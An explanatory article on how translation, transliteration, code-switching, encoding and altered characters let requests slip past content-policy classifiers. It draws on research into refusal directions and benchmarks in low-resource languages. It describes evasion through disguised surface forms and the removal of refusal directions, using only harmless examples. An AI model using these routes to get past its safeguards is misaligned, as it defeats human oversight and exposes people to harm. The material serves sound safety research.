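# Multilingual and obfuscated requests as a way past content-policy classifiers

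## What is a content-policy classifier, and what does it mean to evade one?

A content-policy classifier is a program that scores a request or an answer against a written policy and flags anything that scores above a set level. Companies that run chatbots and other AI services use these classifiers alongside the language model that talks to the user, so that a request for help with fraud or weapons is checked independently of that model. Policies differ between companies, but most cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and those of the leading laboratories also cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

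Many of these classifiers were trained mainly on plain English or a handful of widely written languages. Microsoft, for example, tells customers that it trained and tested its text classifiers for those four common categories on eight languages, and that accuracy and false positives may vary in others. A forbidden request can therefore arrive in a form that was rare or absent in the classifier's training data. Some people choose such a form on purpose, but far more often people are writing the way they normally do.

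### The path of a request

A request to a well-protected service can go through four checks. The first is a classifier that reads the request before the assistant model (the language model that answers the user) starts to reply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly released classifier of this kind, lists what the service can do next: allow the request, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it for closer inspection.

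If the request gets past the classifier, the assistant model may still refuse to answer, because its developer trained it to. A refusal by the model and a block by the classifier look much alike to the user, but they come from different training and often from different programs, and one can fail when the other works.

Next, a classifier reads the answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a flagged request returns an error, while a flagged answer that the user is already reading breaks off partway. Some answers look harmless without the question, so Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request while the assistant model is still writing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how the company limited the computation this requires. A lightweight classifier screens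 every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which in one version received about a tenth of the traffic. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. However, its policy covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hate speech has a much less clear boundary.

The fourth check comes after the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company looks for patterns across many conversations and accounts and responds with warnings and bans. In the first half of 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The bans cover all kinds of violations, including use from countries the company does not serve, so they do not measure the number of forbidden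 requests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists similar layers for its own models (trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection) and acknowledges that the checks will sometimes stop legitimate work.

Early content-policy filters matched text against lists of banned words. Later ones learned from labelled examples which short runs of words went with abuse, and *Aetheria* (2025) notes that deliberate misspelling could fool both. Toxicity scorers rated numerically how abusive a comment looked; the best known, Perspective, closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) fault the trained classifiers of that period for needing thousands of hand-labelled examples and for missing sarcasm and coded insults. Next came guard models, which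 are classifiers built from a language model. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, sorts requests and answers into safe and unsafe under six risk categories, as *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) recounts. Classifiers with fixed categories must be retrained whenever the policy changes. *CoPE* (2025) describes newer guard models that instead take the written policy as part of their input.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

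A guard model yields a score almost as a by-product. Given a request, it computes a raw number for each word it might output next, including "safe" and "unsafe". Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, convert the two numbers, here *s* and *u*, into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

If *u* is 2 and *s* is 1, the score is about 0.73. A service with a threshold of 0.5 flags that request, while a service with a threshold of 0.8 lets the same request pass. A lower threshold flags more acceptable requests by mistake, and a higher one misses more requests that break the policy. Companies offer the threshold as a setting. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives "medium" severity as the default for both requests and answers.

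Suppose a service receives a million requests, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break its policy. Its classifier misses 10% of the forbidden requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of the permitted ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Share of forbidden requests that the classifier lets through | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
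| Recall | Share of forbidden requests that it catches | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | Share of permitted requests that it flags | 9,990 of 999,000, or 1% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 900 of 10,890, or about 8% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | About 0.15 |

So 100 forbidden requests get through, and the classifier flags about eleven permitted requests for every forbidden one it catches. There are so many false alarms because the 1% false alarm rate applies to a group 999 times as large as the forbidden one. These errors can't be seen from accuracy alone. Google points out in its teaching material on machine learning that a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of the items are positive. In the example above, such a model would be 99.9% accurate, while the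 working classifier would be only 99.0% accurate.

Papers on guard models most often report F1, which also depends on the mix of forbidden and permitted requests. The same classifier's F1 rises from 0.15 to 0.94 on a test set that is half forbidden and half permitted, with both error rates unchanged. A high published F1 is therefore a poor guide to what share of flags will be right in live traffic. The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* has an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 over seven test sets, with a miss rate of 9.5% and a false alarm rate of 4.3%. At those rates, the imaginary service would flag about 43,000 permitted requests, and about 2% of its flags would be right. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in real traffic, since some of the test sets include harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous.

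Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Some developers build the choice into the model. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with two versions, one that treats borderline content as unsafe and one that treats it as safe. But changing the threshold does not make a classifier that learned one policy good at applying another. Ding and colleagues had annotators check and grade 4,000 items on five levels of severity, then drew the line between permitted and forbidden in three different places. Even with a separate threshold tuned for each line, the F1 of Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard model, was 19.2% lower on requests under the loosest policy than under the strictest.

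AUC, the last of the common measures, doesn't depend on the threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that the model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, which here means a forbidden request above a permitted one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A high AUC can be misleading across languages. For example, forbidden requests in English might score around 0.9 and permitted ones around 0.2, with the threshold at 0.5. In a second language, those scores might fall to around 0.4 and 0.1. The ranking is just as good, so the AUC is just as high, but the classifier now misses nearly every forbidden request.

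### The same meaning in another form

The surface form of a text is its language, script, spelling and formatting, as distinct from its meaning. Five kinds of change to surface form recur in research on classifiers. The table applies each one to a harmless question, "When does the library open?"

| Change | Example | An everyday reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | पुस्तकालय कब खुलता है? (Hindi) | Hindi is the writer's first language |
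| Transliteration: writing a language in another script | Pustakalay kab khulta hai? | The keyboard has Latin letters |
| Code-switching: mixing languages in one message | Library kab khulti hai? I have to return a book. | The writer uses both languages every day |
| Encoding: replacing letters with a code | --- .--. . -. (Morse code for "open") | Radio hobbyists and programmers use codes routinely |
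| Altered characters | When does the l1brary 0pen? | Typing slips, slang, play |

A keyword filter for "library" would match one of the five rows. Guard models do much better, though their advantage varies with the language and the kind of change.

Such a change is called obfuscation when the writer makes it to keep a filter from recognising the text. That purpose is not visible in the text itself, and most people who write in these forms are not evading anything. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes multilingual communication and the mixing of dialects as common in everyday language in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Encoded text is harder to judge. Programmers often work with it, but few people use Morse code to ask a chatbot an ordinary question, so a service might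 reasonably look more closely at such a message.

Flagging requests for their language or script alone would be a poor rule even on statistical grounds. If one Swahili request in a thousand breaks the policy, a classifier that flags all Swahili requests is wrong 999 times out of a thousand, and each error affects someone with an ordinary question. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a classifier can also learn this bias from its training data if the foreign-language examples are mostly attacks. Its training data therefore includes both forbidden and permitted examples in each of its 46 languages.

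### What "low-resource" means

Research in this field sorts languages by how much digital text exists to train on. AI developers seldom publish the mix of languages in their training data, so researchers fall back on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, draw the lines as follows:

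| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in their study |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The tiers do not correspond to the number of speakers. Hindi is in the same tier as Greek and Hebrew, which have far fewer speakers, and Dutch is one tier above all three. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers. Other studies set the boundaries differently, so "low-resource" may not cover the same languages from one paper to the next.

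Mustafa and Wu argue that the label "low-resource" runs together three kinds of shortage. A language can lack training text, a shortage that the Common Crawl tiers approximate. It can lack test sets that measure whether safeguards work in it. Or it can lack institutions, meaning research groups, trained annotators and a say in how others design the tests. These shortages often occur together, but not always. Bengali is short of training text by the usual measures, yet researchers have built safety tests for it with material written by native speakers. Central Asia, the indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa remain largely absent from safety testing. Of the 27 safety test sets that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, seven mainly targeted low-resource languages.

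More web text may narrow a performance gap in a language that lacks training data, but it doesn't show whether a classifier works in that language. If no one has tested the classifier in that language, an absence of reported failures is not evidence of safety.

### Two conditions for a successful evasion

An evasion succeeds only if the classifier fails to flag the request and the assistant model still interprets it correctly and answers it. If the service also runs a classifier on answers, that classifier must fail to flag the answer too.

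Researchers measure the outcome with a bypass rate, the share of forbidden requests that draw an unsafe answer. Some report a conditional bypass rate, which counts only requests that the system handled safely in English. If a system handles 950 of 1,000 forbidden requests safely in English, and 190 of those draw an unsafe answer after translation, the conditional rate is 190 out of 950, or 20%. The conditional rate isolates the effect of the change in form because it leaves out requests that would have succeeded anyway.

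A bypass requires the classifier to miss the request and the assistant model to answer it, so the disguise that best evades the classifier may not be the most dangerous one. Suppose a heavy encoding gets past the classifier 90% of the time, but the assistant model understands and answers only 10% of the requests that get through, for a bypass rate of 9%. A plain translation gets past only 40% of the time, but the model answers half of those requests, for a bypass rate of 20%. A test of the classifier alone would wrongly rank the encoding as more dangerous.

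Extra layers help less when they fail on the same requests. If a classifier misses 10% of forbidden requests and the assistant model answers 10% of whatever reaches it, 1% of forbidden requests get an unsafe answer. But if both do badly in the same language, the assistant model may answer most of the requests that the classifier misses. The bypass rate then climbs towards 10%, although each layer performs as well as before when tested alone. This is a concern because Aziz and colleagues found that assistant models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages that they refuse in high-resource ones. This can happen because a model learns languages from a vast body of general text, while its safety training is mostly in English.

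An attacker who disguises a request gets a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, first plainly and then under two kinds of disguise. Its accuracy was 74.2% on the plain version, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less. Translating a request into a language that the assistant model reads well may reduce its accuracy very little.

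## Why can a model understand a request that its safeguards miss?

A model can understand a request that its safeguards miss for at least four reasons, which often act together. Researchers still disagree about whether the model fails to detect the harm in these requests or detects it and answers anyway.

### Four causes of the gap

Safety training, which is mostly in English, uses far fewer examples than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text in many languages. Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) get no explicit safety training in African languages, according to Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Some guard models cover many languages, but Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that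 these models were trained largely on machine translations of English safety data. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a guard model can do well in English and badly in other languages because its training gave it no practice in telling permitted from forbidden content in those languages. Results for a guard model trained on 11 languages fit this explanation. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that it has an average F1 of 0.88 on requests, with little variation between languages.

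Sometimes a safeguard misses a request because it understands the language poorly. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models", which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of a fixed set of options, such as whether a request is harmful. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 percentage points of accuracy in Tamil compared with English, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer's Qwen3.8 model lost 15.0 points, while its model built on a different base lost 3.0. When Du and colleagues trained their own models, a few thousand examples in the target language reduced the large losses but did not eliminate them. Some apparent safety failures are therefore failures to understand the language, and a safety team can inherit this weakness from the base model.

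A classifier may also miss a request because it is often much smaller than the assistant model it protects. It has to read every exchange, so companies have a reason to keep it cheap to run. With far fewer parameters, it may fail to follow a sentence that the assistant model understands easily. Sabadin and colleagues compared the 0.6-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of a guard model on how well they ranked hateful statements above similar but harmless ones. The average AUC across nine languages was 0.65 for the smaller version and 0.81 for the larger. But in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. A bigger classifier seems to help mainly in languages that its training already covered well.

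A classifier may also miss a request because of how it takes in text. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces called tokens, and only strings that were common in the text it was built from get a token of their own. In a tokeniser built mostly on English, "library" is probably a single token. The Amharic for library, ቤተ መጻሕፍት, has seven letters, each of which takes three bytes in UTF-8, the standard computer encoding. A tokeniser with no tokens for these letters falls back on bytes and may cut the phrase into more than 20 tokens, which the model must in effect reassemble before it can judge the request. If the classifier and the assistant model use different tokenisers, the classifier may get fragments where the assistant model gets whole words.

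It is unclear how much fragmented script affects safeguards in particular. Native speakers who read model outputs for Oppong and colleagues saw repeated prompts and corrupted script in Amharic. But the team measured about as weak a safety signal in Hausa, which uses the Latin alphabet, so fragmented script can't be the whole explanation.

Finally, a classifier can learn which words tend to appear in forbidden messages without learning what makes the messages forbidden. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". The same words are harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present but alarming from an adult the child doesn't know.

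Researchers tested five open hate-speech detection systems in eleven languages, using two sets of statements. One set was hateful but contained no slurs. The other was harmless but shared words with hate speech, for example replies that quote an insult to condemn it. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two sets reliably worse than individual native speakers did. The crudest system, a list of offensive words, flagged 53% of the harmless English statements. It flagged none of the Hindi statements, because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari and the test statements were in Latin letters.

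Sabadin and colleagues conclude that classifiers should learn to recognize what a message does (demand secrecy, extract money, threaten), since these acts recur in every language even though the words differ. That is plausible but untested, because nobody has built the test sets needed. All three authors have ties to a company that develops systems of this kind. The guard models in their test were designed to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech.

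Du and colleagues also found that models' accuracy hardly changed across languages when they identified a text's topic, but fell by 6.1 points on average when they judged whether the text was toxic. A model can apparently identify the topic of a Thai sentence and still misjudge what the sentence implies.

Scarce data does not predict every failure. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of assistant models in ten languages and found that 22 were least safe in English. Sixteen of the 22 belonged to a single model family, so a developer's choices probably matter too. Poor translation of the test prompts explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts became in particular languages.

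### Does the model fail to recognise the harm, or fail to act on it?

An answer to a harmful request in Amharic looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers examine activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. They can treat each list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions and look for directions in that space that are associated with a particular behaviour. Earlier work on English had found a direction associated with refusal. Models stopped refusing when researchers removed it from the activations, and refused harmless requests when they added it.

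Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether other languages share this direction. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, computed the direction from English alone and removed it while the models answered in each language. The models largely stopped refusing in all of them. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with the models complying with around 90% or more of harmful prompts. In Yoruba, however, the models already answered most harmful prompts. Adding the direction to Gemma 2 only cut compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, while in most other languages compliance fell to zero.

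So the mechanism of refusal appears to be shared, at least among languages in which a model refuses reliably. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to an earlier step, in which the model only partly detects the harm. In English, harmful and harmless prompts formed two clearly separate clusters of activations. In other languages the clusters were less distinct, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between them. However, the team's measure of separation fits this explanation imperfectly. In Llama 3.1, the clusters were better separated in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22, compared with 0.50 in English), but the model refused far more often in German.

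Recognising harm and refusing may be separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three open models on English prompts, comparing activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the fixed template text that follows it. At the end of the request, activations for harmful prompts that the model went on to answer clustered with those for other harmful prompts, but by the end of the template they clustered with those for prompts that the model answers.

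Zhao and colleagues also took harmless requests and added a question asking whether they could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along a harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction left the answer at no. This is good evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, although it comes only from tests in English.

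### The harmfulness direction in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested the same possibility in low-resource languages. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each, and ran three open models on them. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
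|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

Another language model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92.5% of 600 responses in low-resource languages, and most of its errors were answers labeled as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages may be even lower. It also labeled garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals, so not every non-refusal was a harmful answer.

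The harmfulness direction is the difference between two averages, scaled to length 1. Take the mean activations over harmful prompts, μ(harmful), and over harmless prompts, μ(harmless), at one layer of the model:

*v* = (μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)) / ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*) is its projection on that direction:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

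Suppose the activations have two dimensions, the harmful mean is (3, 4) and the harmless mean is (0, 0). The difference has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which have thousands of dimensions.

Aziz and colleagues computed the direction from the ten high-resource languages together, at the layer where removing it reduced refusal most. Removing it brought refusal of harmful prompts in those languages close to zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction does affect refusal. They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of them and far above chance in all of them. In several languages the AUC was high but the refusal rate was low, which means the model often failed to refuse harmful prompts even though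 its activations contained information that distinguished them from harmless ones.

This information may partly or wholly reflect topic rather than harm. The harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups also differ in topic. A direction that tracked topic would separate them too, and Du and colleagues found that topic survives translation well. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two other collections of harmful prompts, one translated by native speakers and one written or edited by Indonesian speakers. Gemma's best classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy across the harmful and harmless groups, but the harmless prompts came from the original source. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would make a stricter test.

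### How shifted scores defeat a threshold

The model can have the information and still not refuse, partly because harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range associated with refusal. Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals by adding the direction to the activations, and they had to add more of it for lower-resource languages.

To see how much damage a shift can do, suppose that scores in every group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a prompt counts as harmful if it scores above 2.

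| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of harmful prompts | 4 | 2.2 |
| Mean score of harmless prompts | 0 | −0.5 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| Miss rate, threshold 2 | 2.3% | 42% |
| False alarm rate, threshold 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Miss rate, threshold 0.85 | 0.1% | 9% |
| False alarm rate, threshold 0.85 | 20% | 9% |

In English, the threshold lies two standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the system misses only 2.3% of harmful prompts. In the other language, it lies 0.2 standard deviations below, and the system misses 42%. The system still ranks prompts nearly as well as it does in English. With these normal distributions, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a distance of 2.7 gives an AUC of 0.97.

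A threshold of 0.85, halfway between the mean scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the low-resource language, brings both error rates in that language down to about 9%. The same threshold would flag 20% of harmless prompts in English, so each language needs its own. Even with its own threshold, the low-resource language has four times the English error rate, because its harmful and harmless prompts have scores that are closer together.

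With real models, Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to choose a better threshold. Keeping the high-resource direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the same few examples. This makes sense because it is easier to estimate one number from a few examples than the thousands that make up a direction.

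They then used the recalibrated scores to steer the models, adding the direction for prompts that scored as harmful and removing it for the rest. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, refusal of harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. Steering improved Qwen and Gemma even without examples in the target language, but it made Llama worse unless such examples were available.

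About a third of harmful prompts still got through, for reasons that differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the recalibrated classifier had wrongly scored as harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly scored as harmful but the model failed to refuse, even with the direction added. In Amharic, the extreme case, Qwen's classifier caught 84% of the harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts were caught and still not refused, a failure that no change of threshold would fix.

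### A much weaker signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in an August 2026 study. They used machine translation to put Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that an assistant model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and then rewrote each question to suit local culture. The result, LoDNA, is closer to how people write than the uncorrected translations used in most of this research.

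They computed a refusal direction from English prompts, *r*, as the difference between the harmful and safe means, this time without scaling it to length 1. They computed the same difference, *d*, in each African language and asked how much of the English signal it retained:

retained share = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*) × 100%

The retained share is the gap between the mean harmful and harmless scores in the target language, as a percentage of the gap in English. In the invented example above, it would be 2.7/4, or about 68%. The retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 tabulated combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. With literal translations, six of the 12 values were negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

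Cultural rewriting made little difference to this result. Within each language, the directions for the literal and rewritten questions were almost parallel, so the main difference seems to be between English and the other language. The models also gave standard refusal phrases a probability of only about 1%. That measure would miss refusals phrased in unexpected words, but native speakers who read the outputs also found examples of compliance, including a coherent Swahili answer from Mistral to a harmful request.

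The AUC can be above 0.85 even when under 10% of a signal is retained, because the retained share measures the distance between two means, while AUC depends on that distance relative to the spread of the scores. If the gap in the invented example shrank from 4 to 0.4 and the standard deviation stayed at 1, the AUC would be only 0.61 and no threshold would work well. If the standard deviation also shrank to 0.1, the AUC would be back at 0.998.

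The slightly negative shares that Oppong and colleagues found for literal Amharic and Swahili prompts in Qwen 2.5 are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found useful separation for both languages in the same model family. Differences in method might explain the conflict. Oppong and colleagues computed the direction from English alone, and their main African-language results all come from layer 16. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to compute the direction and chose a layer for each model by its effect on refusal. The two studies also used different prompts.

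A study that measures the refusal direction at only one layer could miss similarities between languages that appear at other layers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. At layer 30, where the direction is usually measured in this model, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The two were much better aligned at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik matched English best around layers 20 to 25.

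Ivanova also found that adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had little reliable effect on any language, including their own. These results limit the claim that refusal directions are universal, since Wang and colleagues derived theirs from languages in which the models already refused well.

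| Study | Models and languages | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Open models from four families; 14 languages, with Yoruba the clearest low-resource case | Languages with reliable refusal share a refusal direction | Whether languages with very little text share it |
| Aziz and colleagues | Three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters; 23 languages, six low-resource | Activations can separate harmful from harmless prompts when refusal fails | Whether the direction tracks harm or partly topic; larger models |
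| Oppong and colleagues | Open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters; four African languages | The English refusal signal is mostly weak or absent at the layer measured | Cause and effect; how far fragmented tokens distort the result |
| Ivanova | One open model of 14 billion parameters; three low-resource languages | Transfer comes in degrees, and the signal can sit at other layers | Other models; the accuracy of translations that no native speaker checked |

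Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence on cause and effect, because they changed the activations and watched what the models did. Oppong and colleagues only observed correlations, as they acknowledge, but their prompts are better. The two studies suggest that these models often carry some internal trace of a request's harmfulness in low-resource languages, and that the strength and location of this trace depend on the language and the model. "Recognised without effect" describes some failures well but is probably wrong as a general account.

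### How far this applies to separate classifiers

Most of this evidence concerns refusal in fairly small, open assistant models. A separate classifier only outputs a score, so it has no refusal to trigger. A failure like Qwen's in Amharic, where the system identified the harm but the model did not refuse, has no exact counterpart in a classifier whose flag automatically blocks the request. The four causes at the start of this section also apply to classifiers, as does the problem of shifted scores, which researchers have measured directly in classifiers.

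For each of their 25 decision models, Du and colleagues found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At the same threshold, accuracy averaged 92.6% across the other 13 languages. In Tamil it was 90.0%, so accepted answers were wrong twice as often as in English. The thresholds failed because the models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. The mismatch was worse on safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3.

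New thresholds helped here too. With 50 labelled examples per language, accuracy among accepted answers recovered to 93.7%, and with 500 it reached 94.9%. But to get back to 95% in Tamil, the models could accept only 60% of their own answers, compared with 85% in English. The models had also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which changing the threshold can't fix. Safety was only one of seven task categories in this study, so the exact figures may not carry over to a content-policy classifier.

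*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a similar failure on MASSIVE, a collection of everyday commands to voice assistants in many languages. The paper sets a threshold on 1,000 American English examples and applies it to 51 other combinations of language and region. The threshold could absorb an accuracy loss of only about one percentage point. The paper recommends a separate calibration sample for every language a system serves.

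Scores can also shift upwards. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5, and its typical score for harmless statements ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. A fixed threshold therefore gives speakers of high-scoring languages more false alarms and speakers of low-scoring languages more misses. Separate thresholds could spread these errors more evenly between languages but not remove many of them, because this classifier's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language. When a classifier works badly in some language, it helps to check the AUC there first. A few dozen labelled examples may fix most of the problem if the AUC is high, but changing the threshold won't fix it if the AUC is close to 0.5.

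## How much worse do classifiers perform outside English?

Outside English, classifiers range from performing just as well to failing almost completely. On one set of Singaporean texts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 78.9 out of 100 in Singlish, the local form of English, and 2.3 in Tamil. Qwen3Guard scored 79.0 in Singlish and 83.3 in Tamil on the same texts. The size of the gap depends heavily on the languages in a classifier's training data, but also on the design of the test, and some published gaps are misleading.

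### An early test on translated data

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first systematic comparisons of guard models across languages. The team ran four models on seven test sets. Three of the sets existed only in English, so they used Google Translate to translate them into eight languages, including German, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili.

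A high score in English did not guarantee a high score in other languages. On the Aegis test set, the guard model MD-Judge scored 84.6 in English but averaged 35.3 in the other languages, while Llama Guard 3 fell only from 68.8 to 63.7. A company that chose between them by their English scores would have picked the model that performed far worse in the other languages.

Scores were also lower in languages with less text available. Aegis-Defensive, another of the four, scored 63.8 on English chatbot requests, 53.7 in high-resource languages, 45.0 in medium-resource ones and 23.1 in Bengali and Swahili.

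On the XSafety test set, though, Aegis-Defensive seemed to do better outside English (73.1, against 67.6 in English). Every item in XSafety is forbidden, so a classifier that flags more of everything gets a higher score. Yang and colleagues found that this model raised many false alarms in low-resource languages, which probably explains the result.

Llama Guard 2 scored poorly outside English on one test set partly because its policy differed from the test set's. Its non-English F1 rose from 35.8 to 51.8 when it used the test set's policy instead of its own. Under its own policy, the gap between English and the other languages was only 4.5 points.

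### Thirteen systems on Singapore's languages

Yang and colleagues tested only open models. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services and eight open models on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 Singlish texts, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish is an English-based creole that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. About 77% of the texts break the policy, which covers hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. The researchers left every system at its default settings and used a threshold of 0.5 for those that output a probability.

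| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 | 62.0 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 51.8 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
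| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

The Azure, Google and OpenAI rows come from a separate run by the same four researchers, reported in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Of the remaining two systems, the smallest version of PolyGuard averaged 51.6 and ShieldGemma 9B averaged 31.7.

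An F1 of 0.6 out of 100 means the AWS service caught roughly 0.3% of the forbidden texts in Chinese and in Tamil. Tan and colleagues mark both languages as unsupported, so the result reflects the service's language coverage, not its accuracy in languages it supports. It still matters to a customer with Chinese-speaking users, because a classifier may return no flag both when it can't process a message and when it classifies it as harmless.

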